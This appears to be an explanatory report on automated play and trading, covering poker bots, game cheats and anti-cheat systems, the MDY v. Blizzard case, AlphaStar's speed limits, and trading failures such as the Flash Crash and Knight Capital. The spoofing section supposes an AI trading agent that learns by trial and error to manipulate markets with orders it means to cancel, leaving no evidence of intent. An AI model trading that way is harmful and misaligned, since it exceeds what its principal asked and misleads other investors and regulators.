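The best-known poker bot business began with a group of students in Siberia who played the games themselves, according to *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024). After lessons in probability from a university lecturer, about 50 of them came to a dormitory in Omsk each evening to play online through the night.

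Some of the group then wrote a program they called "the brain". In 2012 and 2013 it beat university programs, including Carnegie Mellon's and Alberta's, in a computer poker contest. At first the makers ran it with a few friends. Later they let partners operate their own bot farms in return for a share of the winnings, and poker players began to call the enterprise the Bot Farm Corporation. When sites introduced defences, the makers found ways round them. Eventually they sold the software to anyone who wanted it. Chellel retold the story in Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*.

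Each of the fifty players in the dormitory had to learn poker, but a partner with the brain needed no skill and could run thousands of games a day.

Chellel also found that some private poker clubs that run their own games invited bots in, because customers leave when they see empty tables. People in the business call these "liquidity bots", and the Omsk group founded a company, Deeplay, to supply them. A club that does this has dropped the rule of one player to a hand without telling the people who rely on it. Deeplay's founders told Chellel that they now want to help save online poker by matching people with opponents of similar skill. They have a product to sell, so their account of their motives deserves some caution.

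### QQPK's bots and the stolen cards

In October 2026, QQPK, a site aimed mainly at Asian markets, banned 724 accounts for automated play and other serious violations. Members of the Two Plus Two poker forum had flagged 2,587 suspicious accounts. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports that an anonymous analyst then published a list of 11,469. The analyst concluded from three months of tournament records that bots had played about 17.5 million of 24 million player-hands (one player's part in one hand). If that is right, four or five of the six or seven players in an average hand were bots.

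The analyst ran the same filters on a similar number of PokerStars tournament records and found no matches. Much looser filters picked out three players, who looked like ordinary amateurs. This is good evidence that the filters seldom flag normal play, although QQPK's customers may play differently from PokerStars customers. Hundreds of the flagged QQPK accounts also had names built on the same templates. No outside body has confirmed the total, but QQPK has not denied that it had bots and has promised $300,000 in compensation.

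In a separate scandal, an attacker allegedly tampered with Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, two programs that help professionals play many tables at once. The attacker could then watch opponents' screens and see their hole cards without breaking into any poker site, according to *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026). The software may have reached more than 1,000 users, but *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement* (Sofen, 2026) puts the known targets at about 30 high-stakes players. One of them, Ignacio Moron, reported losing $60,000 in 15 minutes.

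The sites reacted differently. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) describes one site that banned a suspect account after a warning, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the victims. Americas Cardroom reviewed two million hands, found no evidence of cheating and refused refunds.

A coach, Patrick Howard, had flagged the player at the centre of the scandal from 32,780 hands, a quarter of the number in the calculation above. With the same standard deviation, a sample of that size is enough to detect a win rate of 10 big blinds per 100 hands, and somebody who sees the other players' cards can win much faster than an honest expert. Individual decisions can also reveal this kind of cheating, and GGPoker has added a check for players who make the right decision far too often against cards they should not be able to see.

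GGPoker also banned all third-party poker software, including displays that show statistics about opponents during play (PokerNews, *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD*, 2026). It introduced screenshot blocking (Mitchell, *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*, 2026) and scheduled automated warnings to start on 1 December (Miller, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives with no regulated US poker*, 2026). The ban should make the same attack harder to repeat, but it also takes away the tracking programs that outsiders use to collect hands, and the QQPK analysis depended on such programs.

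### A fee on every pot

Poker sites make money by taking a small fee from the pots, known as the rake, rather than by playing against their customers. Bloomberg puts their combined revenue at about $3 billion a year. Bots pay the rake too, so a site appears to earn more when more bots play.

In the long run, though, everything the site keeps comes from players' deposits. If casual players deposit $100,000 and winning players withdraw $40,000, the site keeps $60,000. If bots win and withdraw another $20,000, the site keeps only $40,000, however many pots the bots played, because the casual players run out of money sooner and pay rake on fewer hands. Bots add to revenue only if they lead people to deposit more, which they can do by keeping tables busy. A site therefore has good reason to remove bots that win heavily, but a much weaker reason to remove bots that fill seats and roughly break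 even.

The harm to a site also takes time to appear. Chellel, whose investigation is quoted in Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), found that hobbyists were giving up the game and warned that its economy would collapse without their money. But a site collects its rake immediately and loses customers over months. Some of those customers quit online poker entirely, so competing sites share the loss. A club that expects to close within a year may not care about losing future customers.

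An organiser's own count of its bots is unreliable, because a high count means refunds and bad publicity. QQPK's 724 bans are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The forum members who investigated QQPK did not claim to have proved that its operator was involved, and they asked for an independent security review. A reviewer with the site's records could examine every player's hole cards, including cards folded without being shown, which ordinary tracking software does not record.

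## Software that aims, clicks and gathers goods in video games

In many video games, unlike in poker, deciding what to do is easier than doing it. In a first-person shooter, where players look through their characters' eyes and try to shoot one another, everybody knows where to aim, and the winner is usually whoever aims there first. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to what they see, and they often miss, so designers could base the contest on speed and accuracy. An aimbot, a program that aims for the player, removes both limits. Sellers often bundle it with a wallhack, which shows opponents through walls.

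In online worlds such as World of Warcraft, players gather herbs, ore and coins and trade with one another, and the price of a herb depends on how long a person takes to find one. Suppose a player picks 60 herbs an hour for two hours a day, or 120 herbs. A bot working at the same pace around the clock picks 1,440, as many as twelve players. The bot needs no unusual skill or speed, because the price depended only on gathering being tedious.

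### Checks on the server and on the player's computer

In an online game, the publisher's server keeps the official record of the match, while each player's computer draws the picture and sends in that player's actions. The publisher can't fully trust the player's computer, because a cheater controls their own. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a simple game that let the player's computer work out who had won a battle and report the result. A cheater could win by altering one message, but this stopped working once the server recalculated every battle itself. A server can also withhold the positions of opponents who are out of sight, so that a wallhack, which lets a player see opponents through walls, has no positions to display. These checks add work for the server and can slow a fast game. They also don't stop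 an aimbot, which aims for the player, because all its shots are legal moves.

The server can use statistics to detect aimbots, much as Regan does to detect cheating in chess. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the path of a player's aim around each kill. On real matches of the shooter Counter-Strike 2, with 5,486 players, it caught up to 90.7 per cent of cheaters with a false positive rate of 4.1 per cent. If one player in 100 cheats, a detector that accurate would flag about 91 cheaters and 406 honest players in every 10,000. Somebody therefore has to review the recordings before banning anyone, and the detector helps by marking the suspicious moments. Its true error rate is uncertain because the platform that supplied the matches also decided who counted as a cheater and may have missed some.

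Publishers also install anti-cheat software on the player's computer. The simplest kind checks for altered game files and known cheat programs. It has trouble with cheats that have equal or higher permissions, so many publishers use a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full access to the computer's memory and hardware. Most of these drivers start with the game, but Vanguard, which protects the shooter Valorant, starts when the computer does and keeps running when nobody is playing.

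A program with that much access can read private data or crash the machine, and so could an attacker who took it over. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system. Alangari and Alharbi report that two of the four, Vanguard and FACEIT AC, had clear rootkit-like properties. They also cite a legal analysis which argues that EU privacy law generally requires informed consent before anti-cheat software looks beyond the game, and that most publishers describe their scanning too vaguely to obtain it. Chess.com asks for similar access only in prize events, while Valorant's publisher asks for it from everyone who plays on a PC.

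Kernel access does seem to give some protection. In late 2023, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues ran 14 tests on the software protecting 11 shooters (*Anti-Cheat*, 2024). Most of the tests imitated something a cheat program might do. Valorant and Fortnite, which both use kernel drivers, scored highest. The team then collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats. Games with stronger protection had more expensive cheats, with a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price. Over 37 days, cheats for Valorant were available on average 50 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Counter-Strike 2, which had no kernel driver.

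The sample is only 11 games, and the availability figures come from the sellers' own status pages. Overwatch 2 also did fairly well without a kernel driver, helped by heavy penalties and a rule requiring a new phone number for each new account. All 11 games had cheats for sale. Collins and colleagues estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people a month bought cheats from 80 websites, a wide range because they had to guess what share of visitors paid. Strong protection doesn't end cheating, but it appears to make it more expensive and less reliable, which will deter some players.

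### Aimbots that only read the screen

Some aimbots never touch the game's files or memory. They use image recognition to find opponents on the screen, working from the same information an honest player has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, explain why these aimbots are hard to detect. A memory scan finds no tampering. They also can't follow opponents through walls, so they don't produce one of the clearest signs of cheating. A detector has to judge the aim alone, which cheat makers try to make look human.

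Wang and colleagues propose detecting aimbots by putting patterns on walls and other scenery that image-recognition software mistakes for a player but that mean nothing to a person. An aimbot repeatedly locks on to these decoys, while an honest player's aim passes over them. Other patterns, placed on the players' characters, hide the characters from the aimbot. Against one openly available aimbot, the decoys worked 96.9 per cent of the time and the camouflage 85.1 per cent. The false positive rate in simulation was about one in 54,000.

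Repeatedly aiming at an empty wall is stronger evidence of cheating than good aim, because a skilled player has no reason to do it. This test resembles GGPoker's check for players who act as if they could see hidden cards. But a result against one aimbot doesn't show how long the decoys would keep working once cheat makers knew about them.

### What the ban figures measure

The ban totals that publishers announce depend heavily on the size of the game. Krafton's *March Anti-Cheat Report* (2026) lists 527,899 bans in one month for Battlegrounds Mobile India, while the makers of Critical Ops (2026), a smaller shooter, banned 27,742 accounts in all of 2025. Publishers also count accounts rather than people, so a cheater banned on five accounts in turn adds five to the total.

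Some publishers also report a "match infection rate". For the shooter Battlefield 6, this is the share of matches affected by at least one suspected cheat. In March 2026, EA, the game's publisher, blocked 333,832 cheating attempts, and the infection rate ranged from 2.30 to 3.27 per cent. In May, EA blocked fewer attempts, 218,695, but the rate was higher, ranging from 3.14 to 5.61 per cent. The number of blocked attempts is therefore a poor guide to how many matches cheats affect.

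The May figures also show how quickly cheat makers respond. When ranked matches began on 12 May, EA switched on several new defences it had saved up. The infection rate fell from 5.61 per cent on 11 May to 3.14 per cent on 19 May. EA_Rtas, a community manager, reported in *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Metrics - May* that most cheat makers then changed their methods. By the end of the month the rate was back at 5.09 per cent. EA's next step was to enforce a hardware check on the 1.24 per cent of active accounts it had been excusing. It believed most of these accounts belonged to cheaters, but some belonged to honest people whose computers needed an update.

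An infection rate of 5 per cent means that one match in 20 has a cheater. In matches of 60 players, that takes only about one cheater per 1,200 players, if cheaters are spread evenly. Each one spoils the match for the other 59 players, which is one reason publishers accept intrusive software to catch a tiny minority.

Apex Legends, another shooter that EA publishes, uses a narrower definition. According to GameRiv's *Apex Legends Season 26 Apparently had the "Lowest Match Infection Rate" to Date*, it counts matches containing a player whom others reported at least three times and whom the studio, Respawn, later banned. A cheater whom nobody reports doesn't raise the rate. Respawn announced a record low for Season 26, with more than 92,000 bans. It announced another for Season 28, which ran from February to May 2026 and brought 139,697 bans, according to Aziz's *Respawn Says Apex Legends Hit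 Its Lowest Match Infection Rate Ever*. Bans rose by about half between the two seasons, while the rate Respawn measures fell.

Ban totals also include mistakes. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* that the game wrongly banned about 1,000 players after an update on 18 November 2026, and that Respawn reversed the bans within two days. An error that large is easy to notice, but a player who is wrongly flagged alone may find it much harder to get a hearing.

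### Bots that gather goods

Many of the accounts banned from the shooter Escape from Tarkov never gave anyone an advantage in a fight. Insider Gaming reported that only 54 per cent of the 25,000 players banned between January and March 2026 were cheating. The rest had done things like trade game goods for real money or run bots to level up their characters.

The largest single purge came in March 2026, when Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike 2, banned 960,000 accounts that belonged to farming bots. Its project lead confirmed the figure in PCGamesN's *Valve VAC bans a million CS2 accounts in one day*. The game gives people cases for playing, which they can sell to other players. HotHardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 1 Million Steam Accounts In Massive Farmer Bot Purge* puts the profit on each case at a few cents. That is too little to be worth a person's time, but if each of 960,000 accounts made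 three cents a week, their owners would share $28,800 a week.

The effect of bots on prices depends on what they gather. Bots that pick herbs make herbs cheaper, which hurts new players who earn their money by picking them and helps everyone who buys them. Bots that kill monsters for newly created coins add money to the game, so prices in general tend to rise. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022), a study of the online game RuneScape, lists bot farms among the things that can make inflation worse, along with growing numbers of advanced players, who produce a lot of gold, and a shortage of "gold sinks", the parts of a game that take currency out of circulation. A rise in prices is therefore weak evidence about bots. Comparing prices just before and after a mass ban would be more informative, especially alongside the price of something the bots didn't gather.

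### MDY v. Blizzard

Michael Donnelly, a programmer who played World of Warcraft, wrote a bot called Glider in March 2005. It moved the mouse and pressed the keys to fight through the game's early levels while its user was at dinner or the cinema. Before selling it, Donnelly read the agreements that players had to accept and concluded that they didn't prohibit bots. Blizzard, the game's maker, disagreed, and that September it launched a scanner called Warden and banned most Glider users.

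Donnelly's company, MDY, changed Glider so that Warden seldom found it, and by September 2008 had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million. In an email, Donnelly said the strategy was to make detection "bad business" for Blizzard, which had limited staff and didn't want to ban innocent customers. Blizzard spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots. It also argued that it lost subscription fees because Glider users reached the top levels in fewer weeks. MDY replied that Glider hardly affected other players and helped disabled people play.

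In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered whether players who used MDY's Glider bot infringed Blizzard's copyright. Running the game copies it into the computer's memory, and players need Blizzard's permission to make that copy. If using a bot ended that permission, every Glider user would be infringing copyright and MDY would be liable for helping them. The court held that the permission did not end, because the ban on bots was a covenant, meaning an ordinary promise, and not a condition that limited what the licence permitted. Breaking the ban was therefore a breach of contract but not copyright infringement.

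The court added that a breach can infringe copyright only if it involves something copyright protects, such as copying or adapting the work. It borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a contract lets a reader make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. A reader who made a hundred copies would infringe copyright, while one who read the last ten pages would only break the contract. Without this limit, a software company could turn anything it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

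This mattered because contract damages generally cover only the actual loss, while copyright damages can reach $150,000 per work. A contract also usually binds only the people who agreed to it, and the bot's seller may not be one of them.

Blizzard still won on another ground. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids selling technology that gets around controls on access to a copyrighted work, and the Ninth Circuit upheld MDY's liability for helping users past Warden. The court also sent the claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts back for trial. Vanderford (2010), in *9th Circ. Says WoW Bot Creator Violated DMCA*, noted that the ruling contradicted another appeals court. Collins and colleagues say they found no successful case of this type against cheat sellers, but Blizzard's case against MDY is one if a bot counts as a cheat. Blizzard's victory depended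 on having built Warden, because with only a written ban on bots it would have had to rely on the contract claims.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AI researchers have also built programs that openly play against people. They wanted the programs to win by strategy, and winning by clicking faster would have proved little, so they had to decide how fast a fair machine opponent could be.

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an army and directs dozens of units at once. In matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. DeepMind stressed that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind also capped its rate of play at 600 actions a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30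 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds.

Players objected that averages hid what happened in battle. A limit of 600 actions a minute, measured over 5 seconds, allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use them all in 2 seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. It reached roughly that speed in some fights. Professionals' counts can be high too, but many of their clicks are repeats, whereas AlphaStar could make each one precise and useful. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to use the camera, though that version had trained for less time.

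DeepMind made the version of AlphaStar it published in October 2019 use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any 5 seconds, including camera movements. It worked out the limits with Dario Wünsch, the other professional AlphaStar had beaten. One action could still combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which the game's own counter might record as three. AlphaStar then played anonymously against people who had agreed that they might face it, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The new cap was much tighter, but it still allowed 22 actions in a single second, and no cap on the number of actions limits their accuracy.

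OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players for the game Dota 2, drew a similar complaint in 2018 because it reacted in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised the delay to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how the team played, which it took as a sign that the program's strength lay in teamwork. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters. A person waiting for a single light to flash reacts in close to 200 milliseconds. In a crowded fight people take longer because they first have to notice what matters. OpenAI Five received the positions and health of all visible characters directly as numbers.

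## Financial trading faster than people can supervise

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed to make its matches fair. Stock exchanges have mostly done the opposite, selling fast connections to firms whose programs compete to trade first. As late as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades, and *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) traces the basic design of today's exchanges to that era. Supervision then relied on trading happening at human speed, which let a broker notice a clerk's mistake after a few orders and an official step in when prices were collapsing.

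Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a continuous order book, a list of offers that changes with every new order. The book for one share might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | £10.01 | 100 |
| Buy | £9.99 | 100 |
| Buy | £9.98 | 300 |

Somebody who wants to sell 200 shares immediately gets £9.99 for the first 100 and £9.98 for the rest. The market fills orders at the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, here 2p, is the spread. Market makers are firms that keep both buy and sell orders in the book and earn the spread when others trade with them. Their orders supply most of the liquidity, meaning the amount people can trade without moving the price much. If buyers withdraw their orders, a large sale is filled by whatever orders remain,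 however low their prices.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The US regulators of share trading and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the most famous collapse of this kind. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report at length. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

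The agencies did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market.

The company's selling program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, because it combined manual trading with programs that took price into account.

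High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions, so after several minutes they began to sell as well, often to one another. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

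This passing back and forth also raised trading volume, which set the pace of the original sale. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands, a 9 per cent target rises from 900 contracts a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived.

By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price then fell faster than any supervisor could have reacted. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says it dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts.

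An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. CME had built the safeguard to interrupt chains of stop orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level and can set one another off. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Buyers returned, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

Many individual shares kept falling while the futures recovered. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from the shares' and funds' 2.40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, did not trigger because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen about 9 per cent.

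### Rival accounts of the crash

The joint report treats the mutual fund's sale as the trigger. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and noted that worrying news from Europe had unsettled the markets and that buyers were scarce before the sale began.

Nanex, a market data company, blamed the high-frequency traders. According to its account, quoted on NexusFi, a website for traders, the crash began at 2.42:44, when one or more of these firms reached the limit of what they would hold and sold at once. Nanex also argued that the mutual fund's program always waited for buyers to accept its price. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

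Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini. They found good evidence that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, but this doesn't show that the traders were harmless. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Buying contracts and quickly reselling them works well on a normal day, when somebody else soon wants them, but on 6 May there was nobody to sell them to.

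In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders in the book for more than two hours, though he did not intend to fill them. The CFTC said these orders contributed to the shortage of buyers. But Sarao switched the program off about five minutes before the pause, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. He probably made a fragile market worse, but it is hard to believe that he caused the crash alone. Everyone else in these accounts seems to have obeyed the rules.

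### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fault inside one firm can do as much damage as a shortage of buyers. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code split a large order into small ones and counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old code still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that was activated by the same switch as the old code. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

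When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned it, but staff did not usually read such messages. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, lagged on busy days and couldn't stop an order. Technicians then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven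 servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to Knight's $2 million limit would have ended trading in about a second. Knight would first have had to separate out the positions the account held from other sources, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped trading in under two minutes.

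Since 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Knight had reviewed its compliance with this market access rule and found it satisfactory. The reviewers had listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. After an error with test data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight had fixed the particular system involved.

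Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small beside its $460 million trading loss. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a strong reason to install an automatic stop, so its failure to do so looks more like a lack of foresight than a calculated risk.

### Races to cancel a price

Fast trading can also cost investors money even when every program works properly. Suppose news raises the value of a share from £10.00 to £10.06 while a market maker is still offering to sell at £10.01. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and other firms try to buy before it can. They all have the same public information, but the exchange processes messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message it processes first.

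Budish, Cramton and Shim calculated how this race affects the spread. If N equally fast firms are in the race, the market maker is trying to cancel and the other N − 1 are trying to buy. The market maker therefore loses with probability (N − 1)/N, which is four times in five when there are five firms.

The market maker earns half the spread, h, from each ordinary customer. If ten ordinary customers trade for every piece of news, and each piece of news moves the value by 6p, then with five firms the market maker earns 10h from customers and loses an average of (4/5)(6 − h) in the race. It would break even if h were about 0.44p.

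But the market maker could also stop offering prices and join the other racers, each of whom earns an average of (1/5)(6 − h). It will go on offering prices only if that pays at least as well:

10h − (4/5)(6 − h) = (1/5)(6 − h)

This simplifies to 10h = 6 − h, so h is about 0.55p and customers face a spread of about 1.1p. The number of firms cancels out because (N − 1)/N and 1/N add up to 1. More competitors or faster computers therefore don't narrow the spread. Each firm still has to buy faster equipment, since a firm that falls behind loses every race.

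In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers and communications. They proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executes all trades at the one price that balances supply and demand.

The market maker then has until the end of the interval to cancel. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second, which happens once in 10,000 intervals. If the market maker fails to cancel, the other firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.06. The auction that ended CME's five-second pause in 2010 worked in a similar way.

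The cost of these races was hard to measure because ordinary market records leave out the losers' failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

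The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost about half a basis point of trading volume, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending them would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent, and that such races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London figures because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules.

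Electronic trading has made investors' costs much lower than they were in the days of trading floors, but most of the saving came from automation, which batch auctions would keep. The saving is therefore a weak argument for tolerating an extra 50p under the present system. A more serious difficulty for batch auctions is that the same share often trades on several exchanges. If only one of them switches, its prices can be out of date between auctions, and traders in a hurry may go elsewhere. Exchanges also earn money from selling speed, so few have much reason to switch first. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long used auctions every few seconds, changed to continuous trading in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

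### Spoofing and proof of intent

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade with it. A trader who wants to buy cheaply enters a small buy order and then some large sell orders. Others see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The small order goes through and the trader cancels the large ones. All of this can take less than a second.

Congress banned spoofing in US futures markets in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Intent is central to the offence because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, usually in response to price changes. The same sequence of messages to the exchange can therefore be lawful or criminal, depending on the trader's intent.

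Michael Coscia, a trader from New Jersey, was the first person convicted under the ban, in 2015. The programmer he hired testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders if a fraction of a second had passed, if the small order had gone through, or if anyone began to trade with the large orders. That last instruction was especially damaging, because someone who wants to sell does not usually withdraw the offer when a buyer appears. The trading records were consistent with the code. On CME's exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 per cent of the large ones. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

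Messages served a similar purpose in other cases. Sarao had asked for a function that would cancel his orders if the price came close to them, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Prosecutors used electronic chats against two former Deutsche Bank metals traders, whom a jury convicted of wire fraud in 2020. Jitesh Thakkar's company had written software for Sarao, but that was not enough to prove that Thakkar shared Sarao's intent to spoof. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

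An AI agent could make such evidence scarce. Suppose its principal asks only for profit, and the agent learns by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders makes money. There may then be no instruction to build a decoy and no incriminating chat. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation partly addresses this problem by defining manipulation to include orders that are likely to give misleading signals, without requiring proof that anyone meant to mislead. This rule is easier to apply to software, but regulators have to take care not to catch market makers who cancel orders for ordinary reasons.

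### Pauses, limits and kill switches

Two weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC told Congress of a plan to pause trading in individual shares after large price moves. US exchanges began using such pauses that summer and later added moving price bands that block trades outside them. They also lowered the fall in prices that triggers the first market-wide halt from 10 to 7 per cent, and based it on the S&P 500. Trading halted under this rule four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened each time.

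Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not tell what a basket was worth while some of its shares were halted. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors apparently hurried to sell before the second threshold was reached. On the fourth trading day, the market was open for less than half an hour, and China then abandoned the circuit breaker.

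A pause on the exchange also comes too late for a firm like Knight, which needs to stop bad orders before they leave its computers. Pre-trade limits can do this, but they only partly worked at Citigroup's London office in May 2022, when a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the remaining $189 billion through to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

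The trader had also seen a pop-up warning, but it contained 711 messages, showed only the first few and let the trader dismiss them all without reading the rest. The automatic blocks had prevented most of the damage, but this warning, which relied on a person's attention, had failed. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's orders and prevents new ones. A kill switch would have saved Knight a great deal of money if someone had been willing to use it. A firm that stops trading abandons its customers' orders and may be left with positions it can't sell, so staff are tempted to look for the fault first. Knight's staff also had no guidance about when to disconnect. An automatic trigger avoids this hesitation, but many firms' triggers may go off at once. On 6 May 2010, several market makers'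 systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market when they were most needed.

### Registering and labelling algorithms

Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules have required firms to test their trading algorithms and to tell regulators and exchanges that they use them. Regulators can ask for a description of how the algorithms work. Orders carry codes that identify the algorithm and the people responsible for it, so investigators can separate one faulty or manipulative program from everything else a firm is doing, which Knight's own staff couldn't do in 2012.

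In the United States, the CFTC proposed in 2015 requiring more firms to register and giving officials easier access to their source code. Firms objected that their code was a trade secret and might leak. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules in February 2025 that extend registration to small investors. The rules took full effect in April 2026. Exchanges give each algorithm an identifier so they can switch off one without cutting off the broker's other customers. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer. Customers who write their own programs must register them if they send more than ten orders a second.

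SEBI also distinguishes algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from "black boxes", whose logic they can't. The provider of a black box has to register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining each algorithm and register it again if the logic changes. This last requirement is harder to apply to an AI agent that revises its strategy several times a day than to a program with fixed instructions, because the agent's logic might count as new each time. The threshold of ten orders a second identifies fast programs, which are not necessarily the hardest to supervise. A slower agent could still do a lot of damage, since a single order can be very large.

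### AI trading agents in 2026

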